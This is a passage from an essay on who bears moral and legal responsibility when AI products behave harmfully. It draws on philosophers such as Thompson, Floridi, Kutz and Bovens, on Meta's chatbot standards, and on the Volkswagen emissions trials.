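| Freedom | Could change the rule | Could refuse the contract | Could report the weakness | Could stop the release | Yes |
| Wrongdoing | No, given what the writer knew | No, given what the lawyer knew | No, given what the engineer knew | No, if relying on the checklist was reasonable | Yes, they exposed children to sexualised talk |

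The last column is open to challenge. Nobody at the company knew that the chatbot would flirt with children, and four people who each know a quarter of something do not obviously add up to one who knows it all. Adding up their knowledge is defensible here because they worked on the same product for the same employer, who could have discovered the danger by putting them in a room for half an hour. It would be much less defensible for four strangers. (Courts also disagree about whether to pool employees' knowledge in this way.)

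In an otherwise identical case, a member of the safety team reads all three files two days before the release and sends the launch manager a one-page memo on what the chatbot may say, where the adverts will run and how many children the age check misses. The manager reads it and goes ahead anyway. The product and the harm are the same as before, but the manager now meets all five conditions and is at least reckless. This is no longer a case of many hands, although nothing has changed for the writer, the lawyer or the engineer.

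Whether a manager is responsible for what an unopened memo would have told them depends on why they didn't open it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. He adds that an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake to be responsible for it. It is enough that the executive should have known such mistakes were probable.

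By this standard, the launch manager may be at fault even in the original version, where there was no memo. Specialists tend to check their own part of a product and assume that someone else is checking how the parts fit together. An experienced launch manager ought to know this. If so, relying on a row of ticks was negligent, and an individual was to blame all along. Many supposed cases of many hands probably also involve a negligent individual.

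### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose a bad rule needs the approval of two out of three reviewers, and all three approve it. Each can truthfully say, as an excuse, that the rule would have passed without their vote. Thompson points out that if this excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Each approval meets this test because it would have been necessary if one of the other two had been withheld.

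Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also argue that philosophers are "too quick" to conclude that nobody in a group is responsible. Their theory relies on "avoidance potential", a precise version of the idea that we could reasonably have demanded that a person act differently. A reviewer who could have voted no without much sacrifice had a way to avoid contributing to the rule, whatever the other two did.

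Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to find an individual who caused "the harm that chatbots do to teenagers", but it is much easier to find who dropped a planned test of a chatbot's age check.

Thompson doesn't think that this solves everything. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators may identify everyone who made a mistake, apportion the blame as fairly as they can, and still find that the harm is far greater than all the individual faults put together. Thompson then asks who designed the organization's procedures, and who had the knowledge and power to repair them but did not. Because there are often many designers too, and some have left, he wants organizations to appoint particular people to watch over their procedures and recommend changes. If those people fail, it will be clear who is to blame next time. They need to be independent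 but also know the organization well, which is a difficult combination because insiders with good sources are rarely very independent.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly traces responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation, rather than to the complexity of the technology. The four-person example supports this, because the checklist would fail even if the chatbot were very simple.

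Thompson thinks that inquiries should still name individuals. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately assigning no individual blame. One of its co-chairs said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political calculation, but argues that an analysis that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for later decision makers. Companies that investigate themselves have even stronger reasons to leave names out, as OpenAI did in its account of the sycophancy update.

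### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit these barriers for machine learning. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is "bugs", which developers may treat as unavoidable and therefore as nobody's fault. The third is the computer as scapegoat, which people may blame as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, where companies claim software as their property but accept no responsibility for the damage it does.

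All four have counterparts in AI. A company can describe a harmful reply as an error that any statistical system might make, or say that "the model" decided to send it. A written behaviour policy weakens both excuses, because a reply that follows the policy is neither a bug nor the model's own decision.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose of radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not. Technicians then repeated the dose. Responsibility was hard to assign because the people involved with the machine ranged from several programmers to the company's executives.

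Since then, the work has spread across more companies. One firm may collect the data, another may train the model, and a third may build an app on it. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes the same point about self-driving cars. These often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone could settle in advance who is in command. Van de Poel and his co-authors have a category for groups like this, the occasional collection, whose members have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm.

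David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 study. Many of the engineers did not think the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, partly because they built modules that other people would combine into products. The same year, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see what its suppliers or customers are doing. One meeting would have been enough in the four-person example, but a supply chain has no employer who can call that meeting, and contracts may even prevent the firms from sharing what they know.

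Meta has less of an excuse here because it wrote the standards, trained its own models and ran the apps. Most of the relevant people therefore worked in one hierarchy or under contract to it.

### Floridi's faultless responsibility

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, makes a more radical proposal. He is interested in harms that a network of people, programs or both produce through actions that are each morally neutral. An ethics of intentions copes badly with these harms. If Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and the two together cause a disaster, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause the disaster. Floridi therefore starts with the harm and works backwards:

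1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents whose actions caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent can escape the third step by proving they were not involved. Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, and to know that everyone else knows it. People should then restrain themselves and one another, which may prevent the harm.

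OpenAI's sycophancy update is a good test of Floridi's scheme because each change in it had looked beneficial on its own. Under the scheme, everyone who contributed a change would be fully responsible for the flattery, which would give them a strong reason to find out what their colleagues were adding to the next update.

Floridi names his mechanism after back propagation, a method for training neural networks, but the comparison doesn't support equal shares of responsibility. In training, a program calculates how much a small change in each connection's weight would change the error, and adjusts the weight in proportion. A weight that has no effect on the error stays the same. By analogy, people should bear responsibility in proportion to their influence. Floridi allows for something like this, but as a refinement of his default of equal shares.

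It is unclear whether Floridi's scheme assigns responsibility or only creates incentives. He describes the agents as morally answerable, and even "blameable", but he also writes that the purpose lies in preventing evil and fostering good, "not in blaming or punishing agents". He answers the objection that the scheme is unfair to people who meant no harm by saying that some responsibility is simply tragic, and that in other cases people have had fair warning. But warning people about a penalty only makes it fairer to impose, and doesn't make them blameworthy for something they could not have foreseen.

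His two legal examples support the same conclusion. Dutch traffic law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held that when a third joined them, all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In 1931 the same court had considered a river where three boats could moor side by side and a fourth had tied up next to them. It held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to end the violation. The rulings differ over how easily each party could have avoided the offence, which is close to the ordinary condition that people must be free to act otherwise to be responsible. The cyclists' ruling seems fair largely because each of them had that control.

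Floridi's scheme therefore mainly gives people incentives. It may also track a weaker kind of moral responsibility, the answerability that Kiener attributes to the blameless lorry driver. The incentives have drawbacks, some of which Floridi admits. They may make people too cautious to innovate, and reckless people may rely on careful ones to do most of the worrying. He also concedes that a highly successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral proposal, or resign over it, more easily than a young employee can. A contractor who rates chatbot answers is even less able to object, yet by default would be as fully responsible as the executive.

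The scheme also does not fit the passage in Meta's standards, because classing sensual talk with a child as acceptable is not a morally neutral act. Floridi thinks that when the individual actions are already wrong, dividing up the responsibility is difficult in practice but poses no conceptual problem.

### Is the AI gap just many hands?

Llorca Albareda argues that an AI responsibility gap reduces to an older problem, and that which problem depends on what kind of agent the system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers understand companies. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the problem is one of many hands. Llorca Albareda thinks AI still adds something, because people now have to answer for huge databases and for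 the criteria used in training, and because the systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

This is persuasive about companies but too strong as a general claim. A hobbyist working alone might write a learning program, train it on data from a garden weather station, and find that it does something they could not have predicted. Matthias's argument about lack of control still applies, even though only one person was involved. Llorca Albareda could reply that the hobbyist used other people's software and hardware, which is true but does not explain why the program was unpredictable. The four-person example involves many hands but no unpredictable machine, since the chatbot did what its rule allowed. The two problems can therefore occur separately.

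Llorca Albareda is nearly right about designed misbehaviour. People chose the behaviour, so the main difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. Treating this as a problem of many hands lets us draw on decades of work on governments and companies, but it doesn't solve the problem.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame the wrong person rather than nobody. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and its designers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

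Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves to save time and money.

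Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the pilots are the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

An operator in a crumple zone may also be at fault. The backup driver in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and someone at the company had chosen a behaviour policy that switched off the car's built-in safety features whenever that software was driving. Those features would probably have braked in time. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* counts such outcomes as a failure of the law even though somebody is liable, because the nearest operator may be "the wrong actor".

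Chatbots have no driver or pilot, so blame would probably fall on the contractors who rated the answers, the junior employee who typed the bad example into the standards, or the on-call staff who let OpenAI's cyberattack evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June. Each contributed something, but a contractor who follows a rating guide has about as little control over how a chatbot behaves as the operators had over the design of their control room. According to an essay on AIhub, people in this position also do the constant corrective work that prevents most failures, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

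The Therac-25 is Elish's counterexample, because the technicians mostly escaped blame. She expects crumple zones to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, but these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This is a reason to doubt a company's first account of who was to blame for a scandal, particularly if it names someone junior.

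### Four ways to hold an organization to account

Many people and committees work on a policy, and those who started it have often left by the time anyone sees the results. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes four strategies that a court, a parliament or another outside body can use to hold an organization to account despite this.

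The corporate strategy treats the organization itself as the actor, as the court in New Mexico did with Meta. Under the hierarchical strategy, the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything and then holds subordinates to account internally. Senator Markey followed this strategy when he addressed his questions to Zuckerberg. The hierarchical strategy is quick, but the chief executive may take the blame for something a subordinate hid.

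The collective strategy holds any member responsible for what the whole organization did. Bovens rejects it for most purposes because it ignores differences that matter to guilt. His example is fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, where it makes a substantial difference whether someone was the director who ordered the secret accounts, the finance head who condoned them, or a statistician who was just processing data. Under this strategy, Ravi Sinha, who objected to underage romantic characters at Meta, would be as much to blame as anyone who approved them. The strategy could also discourage objections, because employees who cannot stop a policy would gain nothing by opposing it. Bovens thinks it can suit small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet. It might also suit a board of directors that voted unanimously to release a dangerous product.

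That leaves the individual strategy, which judges each person by what they contributed. Bovens considers it by far the most morally adequate, and compares it to a medical tribunal that determines how far a particular doctor fell short of professional standards. It also needs the most evidence. For the passage in Meta's standards, a tribunal would want the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the record of who approved which pages.

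## Individual accounts: answering for one's own contribution

Bovens's individual strategy depends on the claim that only persons can be to blame, and each of them only for what they did, knew and could have prevented. Many philosophers dispute this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a long disagreement between individualists, who accept the claim, and philosophers who think that a group such as a corporation can be morally responsible independently of its members. An individualist can still want the company to pay compensation, because an organization can owe compensation without being to blame. Insurers, for example, pay for car crashes that none of their employees caused.

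Thompson holds a moderate version of the view, accepting that courts should fine organizations but arguing that individuals should answer too. Even if a company is a moral agent, its members feel the effects of any punishment and its officials have to carry out any reform, so we still have to ask which individuals are responsible. Thompson's test for blame begins with whether a person helped cause the outcome, but many people help cause any large disaster. To decide which of them were important causes, we also have to judge what we expect of people in their positions. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, yet still be one of its most important causes because he neglected his duty.

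### Caretakers

Stricter individualists think a group cannot be to blame at all. A company feels no guilt or shame, so someone inside it has to want to put things right, and blaming "the company" lets each person there leave that to somebody else. Passing the company's blame down to all its members would put some of it on people who knew nothing about the decision or who fought it.

These philosophers still have to explain harms for which no member seems guilty enough. They answer that we usually expect too little of the members. Someone who works in a large organization can do far more damage than they could alone, and is more likely to act on incomplete information, so they have a duty to ask more questions. People with authority over how the group makes decisions also have *caretaker responsibility*, a duty to set up and maintain procedures that stop the group from doing wrong. A dog owner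 has a similar duty, because neither a company nor a dangerous dog can be trusted to consider other people's interests.

Suppose three engineers at a car company review a cheap ignition switch. One calls it unsafe, another has doubts but accepts it, and the senior engineer insists that it is safe. Company rules require a majority vote and a single report, which the senior engineer writes. The board follows the report, as the rules also require, and later triples production. Six drivers die. A strict individualist would blame the senior engineer for not reconsidering when colleagues had serious doubts, and any colleague who raised no doubts outside the formal vote. The individualist would also blame, as caretakers, the people who designed this approval process or knowingly kept it, but would not blame the mailroom staff or an engineer who argued with superiors, wrote to the board and was demoted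 for it.

This can be taken too far, because after any disaster it is easy to think of a procedure that would have prevented it and then blame whoever failed to introduce it. Defenders of the theory accept that an airline's staff may have an excuse if a plane crashes because of a combination of faults that nobody had seen before. But somebody has probably been careless if another plane then crashes for the same reason, even at a different airline. By this standard, OpenAI's staff had a better excuse for releasing the GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test in April 2025 than staff at any AI company would have now.

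### Complicity

Most people who work on a bad policy only help with it. Philosophers who write about complicity try to say when helping is enough to make a person blameworthy, and how much blame that person deserves.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that a person is accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it, whether or not their part changes the result. He discusses the Allied air raids on Dresden in February 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would still have burned if any one plane had been missing. If people were accountable only for the difference they personally made, no airman would be accountable for Dresden, which Kutz thinks is absurd. On his account, a navigator who hates the raid but plots the course is still accountable, because he intends to do his share.

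The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed, arguing in 2007 that accomplices do have to make a difference, although they make it through what other people do. Suppose a policy writer drafts a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with children, the engineers never use it, and the chatbot flirts with children anyway because of something in its training data. Kutz could hold the writer accountable for the flirting as a participant in the project. Gardner could blame the writer for trying to contribute, but not for the flirting. Gardner seems closer to the truth in this case, and Kutz in the case of Dresden, where the airmen produced the result together.

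It is also hard to say what plan an employee has joined. An engineer who keeps Meta's chatbot servers running has joined a plan to build a popular chatbot, but probably not a plan to let it talk sensually to eight-year-olds, which the engineer may not know about. The employees who worked on romance chatbots for users under 18 joined a much more specific plan. Kutz's theory is most useful when people share a fairly detailed idea of what they are doing.

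Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. They separate people who share in planning a wrong, whom they count among the wrongdoers, from people who knowingly contribute to somebody else's wrong. For the second group they suggest a formula, which in simplified form is:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is how responsible the person was for their own act, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that what they contributed to was wrong. B is how bad the wrong was, C is how much the person contributed, and S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they interact. R appears in both halves, so a person who could not have known what they were contributing to bears no blame. An engineer who dislikes a rule but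 trains the model on it has a low S and a high C. A colleague who contributes nothing but hopes the rule will get teenagers hooked has a C of zero and is to blame only for that attitude.

Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps in Zaire that the organisers of the killing controlled. The food kept families alive but also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew at the end of 1994, while other sections stayed for a time. Lepora and Goodin argue that those who stayed were complicit in something terrible but may still have been justified. An employee who keeps working on a bad product to make it safer could offer the same defence, if they do make it safer.

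### Four excuses

One common excuse in organizations is that the person was following orders. The judges at Nuremberg did not accept this as a complete defence and asked whether the person had a real moral choice. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, allows the excuse only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The excuse ought to be weaker in a company, because an office worker who disobeys usually risks dismissal at worst, while a soldier may go to prison. It has some force for a short-term contractor who cannot afford to lose the work.

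Thompson argues that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. He compares them to a sea captain in Aristotle who must either throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain does choose, and we can praise or blame him for it once we have established what he could realistically have done. For example, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. Similarly, an engineer ordered to train a chatbot on a bad rule by Friday may be unable to stop the release, but could write to the safety team about the rule on Wednesday.

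"Someone else would have done it" fails as an excuse because, as Thompson argues, it would excuse everyone, but it can still be a reason to act. In a 1973 example, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do the work faster. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept. If George does accept for this reason, it holds only if he works more slowly than the other chemist would. Similarly, a policy writer who agrees to draft a bad rule because a colleague would have made it worse should be able to show how the colleague's version would have been worse.

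A related excuse is that one's part was too small to make a difference. In Jonathan Glover's classic reply from 1975, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, and every villager goes hungry. The next week, the bandits are worried about their consciences, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers are exactly as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken more than one bean from anyone. It would be ridiculous to conclude that the second raid was harmless. Glover argues that if taking a hundred beans does harm, taking one must do some harm too.

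Contractors who rate a chatbot's answers are in a similar position. If 1,000 of them each approve ten sensual replies, the model learns from 10,000 approvals. Without any one contractor, it would learn from 9,990 and behave in much the same way. The contractors can't all be innocent merely because each contribution is small. Many may still have little to answer for, because they have almost no say over the instructions and may not know whether the user in a sample conversation is a child.

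Whether "I only advised" is a valid excuse depends on what the advice was for. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department wrote opinions that interpreted the law against torture so narrowly that the CIA could go ahead with waterboarding. The lawyers did not interrogate anyone, but their opinions gave interrogators the legal cover they wanted. In 2009 the department's ethics office concluded that two of the lawyers had committed professional misconduct. A senior official overruled that conclusion in 2010 and found only poor judgment. Whichever finding was right, the lawyers did more than supply information, because their opinions removed a legal obstacle to waterboarding.

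Corporate lawyers and ethicists often have the same kind of power. If a product team needs a lawyer's approval before it can use a rule, the lawyer's "advice" is permission. The lawyer can usually defend an approval by saying that it covered only legal risk and that someone else was meant to judge whether the rule was decent, but not if the lawyer had noticed something terrible. An adviser who gives an honest warning and is overruled is in a much better position, because the warning made the harm less likely.

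### Objecting, refusing, resigning and reporting

Objecting to a project shows that a person did not share its purpose, but also that they knew what was wrong with it. If they keep contributing, they can no longer plead ignorance. An engineer who protests about a flirtatious chatbot and then trains it anyway has less of an excuse than a colleague who didn't notice the problem, even though the engineer's attitude is better.

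Whether an objection is enough depends on the objector's power. A junior employee who writes a clear memo to the right person may have done all we could reasonably ask. A senior executive could go to the chief executive, insist on a board discussion or refuse to put their department's name to the product. If they send one sceptical email and then drop the matter, the email is mainly evidence that they understood the problem.

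A person who refuses to do the work stops contributing to it. The company may also have to find a replacement and explain why, which takes time and draws attention. Resigning has the same effects, but the person also loses their influence inside the company. Resigning doesn't undo what they have already done. Someone who builds a harmful feature and leaves quietly before the launch is still to blame for building it, and hasn't warned anyone who could stop it.

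The business ethicist Richard De George used the Ford Pinto case to ask when employees must go public. In his view, an employee may report outside the company if its product will do serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have tried the other internal channels, up to the board if necessary. They are obliged to report only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think publicity will prevent the harm. Michael Davis objected in 1996 that these conditions rarely fit real whistleblowers, most of whom prevent very little. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that employees must speak out when their work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong, even if speaking out is unlikely to stop it.

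Davis's theory better explains why the duty falls on insiders in particular. It also places a heavy burden on them, since whistleblowers often lose their careers. De George's publicity condition seems more relevant to how much risk a person must take. Someone at Meta who knew about the passage on children would have had good reason to expect publicity to work, and the company did remove the passage after a reporter asked about it.

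The Meta employees who warned about the AI companions in 2024 acted in different ways. Ravi Sinha objected early and plainly, and may have won the point, because according to a later message, Zuckerberg said that adults should not have underage characters for romance. Antigone Davis did more than express doubt; she wanted safety staff to push to block the product. Nick Clegg wrote in an email that he thought the approach unwise, and as head of global policy he had more power than either of them. A fair judgment of Clegg would depend on what he did after sending that email.

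The people who approved the chatbot standards are in a worse position than any of these three if they read the passage on children. Their approval was a contribution because it helped turn a draft into the rule that raters and engineers followed. A reviewer who privately disliked the passage but approved it anyway would have a lower S in Lepora and Goodin's formula than an enthusiastic colleague, but the same C.

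### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the clearest case in which courts have judged individuals for designing software to misbehave. The software followed fixed instructions that engineers had written and was not AI, so nobody could say that it had learned to cheat by itself. It detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced its nitrogen oxide emissions. On the road it let them rise, in some cars to as much as 40 times the American limit. Lawyers call this kind of software a defeat device. American authorities exposed the fraud in September 2015.

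Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers found that they could not meet strict new American emissions limits with an engine that customers would want to buy. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that Christian Schütz, the presiding judge in Braunschweig, Germany, traced the key decision in the fraud to a 2006 meeting where three men chose to go ahead with the software.

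According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, some engineers took their concerns about the software to a more senior manager in the autumn of 2006. After a meeting that November, the manager told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. It is unclear whether this was the meeting Schütz had in mind. The engineers deserve some credit for objecting, but those who then helped build the software knew what it was for.

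On 26 May 2025, the Braunschweig court convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial that lasted almost four years and included 175 days of hearings. The managers' positions and sentences below come from Connor (2025), *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, and the judge's reasons come from Claims Journal.

| Defendant | Position | Reasons for the sentence | Sentence |
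|---|---|---|---|
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | Could easily have stopped the fraud, and his superiors listened to him | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Took part in the 2006 decision, but cooperated to some extent | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Thorsten D. | Department head | Cooperated early and was the first to admit the device to US authorities | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
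| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Development chief of the Volkswagen brand | Learned of the rigging only in 2013 and did not stop it | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

The highest-ranking defendant, Neusser, received the shortest sentence. Rank evidently counted for less than how long a person had known and what they could have done about it. The judge put the damage from Neusser's failure to act at almost €27 million, slightly more than one per cent of the €2.1 billion that the four convictions covered. Hadler ran diesel development from 2007 to 2011, after the decision was made, but he had years to reverse it. His sentence was half a year longer than the longest prosecutors had requested for any of the four. Rank did matter between Jelden and Thorsten D., because Jelden was both more senior and less cooperative.

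The court's reasoning partly resembles both theories of complicity. Schütz found that all four had joined a group whose aim was to deceive customers, which is close to Kutz's test for accountability. Their sentences differed largely according to how much each had contributed and known, as Lepora and Goodin would recommend. Thorsten D.'s confession did not make him less to blame for what he had already done, but courts reward confessions partly because they need the evidence. Schütz also reduced all four sentences because the prosecution had taken so long.

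American courts had acted much sooner and against less senior people. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty and cooperated with investigators. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison. That December the same judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years. Schmidt had mostly been involved in the cover-up. He told the judge that he had misled a Californian regulator by following a script that his managers and a company lawyer had approved. Although he was in effect saying that he had followed orders, his sentence was longer than any the men in Braunschweig received.

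Geography explains part of the difference. The FBI arrested Schmidt in Miami as he was returning from a holiday. American prosecutors have also charged Hadler and Neusser, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union. An engineer can therefore serve more time than his superiors if he is arrested in the United States and they remain in Germany.

### The case against the chief executive

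Martin Winterkorn, who ran Volkswagen when the scandal broke, resigned within days and has always denied responsibility. Connor reports that prosecutors allege he knew about the illegal software by May 2014. Winterkorn was due to stand trial with the four managers in 2021, but the court separated his case because of his health. His own trial opened in September 2024 and stopped after a few days when he had an accident. The court has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit for trial, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's November 2026 report *VW-Dieselskandal*, so whether he knew remains legally unresolved.

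heise's *Emissions fraud* describes how the accused blamed one another in Braunschweig. Engineers said that people above them had imposed the manipulation despite their objections. Managers said that they had only received instructions to solve the "problems" and had never insisted on doing so illegally. Winterkorn has described himself as an innocent victim of his employees. It is quite possible for people on both sides to be telling part of the truth. A manager can demand a result that is impossible by legal means, ask no questions about how the staff achieved it, and never give an illegal order. If the manager strongly suspected the answer and avoided hearing it, that is wilful blindness. If the manager just didn't think about it, a charge of fraud is very hard to prove.

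The four convicted managers see themselves as scapegoats, or *Bauernopfer* (literally, sacrificed pawns), according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. They have some grounds for complaint. Prosecutors dropped or settled dozens of investigations, and some of the people involved later testified against the four. Schütz agreed that many others at Volkswagen had taken part, and said that his court would not have approved every one of the settlements. But this shows at most that others should have been tried too. It doesn't make these four less guilty, because each person's blame doesn't shrink as more people share it. The four also differ from the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, who had little control over the systems around them. Hadler, for example, could have stopped the fraud.

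Some of them may still do so. On 24 November 2026 the fifth and last large fraud trial, against six former managers and employees, opened in Braunschweig. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. Four trials are now running in parallel, and the court has scheduled hearings in this one until December 2028. The four managers convicted in 2025 have appealed, so their convictions are not final and the two prison sentences have not begun.

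Prosecutors originally accused eleven people in the fourth case but dropped the proceedings against eight in return for payments. One of the eight was reportedly a former head of Volkswagen's American group, who paid €48,500. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023, and his appeal was still pending when the Braunschweig court gave its verdict in 2025. He also reached a civil settlement with Volkswagen. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) puts the damage attributed to him at about €300 million and his payment under the settlement at €4.1 million. That article and ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) both report that a court in Celle held in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of the settlement was invalid.

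Volkswagen itself paid far more, with total costs so far of over €33 billion, including more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States. It pleaded guilty to three felonies there and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. In Germany it paid €1 billion in 2018 to settle the criminal investigation of the company. It reached both settlements long before any court could decide what Winterkorn had known.

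### Where individual blame runs out

Prosecutors had several advantages in the Volkswagen case. The software had one obvious purpose, the people who wrote it could explain it line by line, and some of them confessed. Even so, the main German cases remain unfinished more than eleven years after the fraud became public. A case about a chatbot could easily be harder. Prosecutors might have to show that a particular rule affected the model's training and that the training led to a particular reply. A written standard with worked examples would help them, but only against people who wrote it, approved it or knew its contents.

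Some harms also have no sufficiently guilty person behind them. Thompson accepts this because he thinks the damage a large organization does can exceed all the individual faults put together. Strict individualists reply that caretakers are to blame for the remainder, which is right when the caretakers had a warning. But if managers set up a sensible review process, every reviewer does a competent job, and the chatbot still harms people in a way nobody had reason to expect, then nobody is to blame, and an individualist should say so. If each reviewer was slightly careless, each deserves slight blame, and the total may seem far too small to the parents of a seriously hurt child.

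More practically, the evidence tends to favour people at the top. Junior staff write the code, the drafts and the test reports, often with their names attached. Senior people give instructions in meetings, ask for results rather than methods, and hear about problems through several layers of managers. Investigators have to rely on what employees remember or say their boss wanted, and employees have reasons to protect themselves. Braunschweig prosecutors have 34 proceedings over alleged false testimony alone. Other people wrote all the documents that New Mexico cited about Zuckerberg's decisions at Meta.

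The less an executive reads about the details, the harder it is to prove that they knew, so an approach that depends on personal knowledge gives executives a reason to avoid the details. Caretaker responsibility is a good moral answer to this problem, because an executive who arranges to hear nothing has failed to look after the organization. But a prosecutor who must prove intention or knowledge cannot use caretaker responsibility in place of that proof, which is one reason some laws make officers liable because of their position.

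## Role-based accounts: answering for one's position

In a role-based account, whoever holds a position with power over a behaviour policy is responsible for it, even if they did not write it or know its details. This makes responsibility much easier to trace, because a company usually records who held which job but rarely what each person knew.

People who make this claim may mean any of three things, which need different justifications.

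*Breach of a role duty* is failing to do what one's job requires. If a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is reading a novel, we blame the lifeguard and not a sunbather who was also reading. The lifeguard's fault is still personal, because the job only determines what the lifeguard should have been doing.

*Answering for subordinates* means explaining what they did wrong, putting it right and sometimes resigning over it. In 1954 Sir Thomas Dugdale resigned as Britain's agriculture minister after his officials mishandled the disposal of some farmland, and told Parliament that he accepted responsibility for their mistakes. A minister can answer for subordinates without having done anything wrong. Accepting responsibility can also be an empty gesture, and Thompson complains of individuals who "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

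*Liability without personal fault* means that the law makes someone pay, or punishes them, for what happened under their authority, however well they did their job. Although this is the easiest version of role-based responsibility for a prosecutor to prove, it is also the hardest to defend morally.

### The responsible corporate officer

American courts have gone furthest towards liability without fault in cases about food and drugs. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him on two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug, although it could not agree on a verdict for the company. Nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. An appeals court overturned the conviction because it thought the law applied only to the company.

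In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence. He acknowledged that some of them might suffer hardship, but they at least had the opportunity to find out about the danger, while the public was helpless. He left it to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees have such a share. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had to say so clearly if it wanted to punish officers for acts they took no part in and did not know about.

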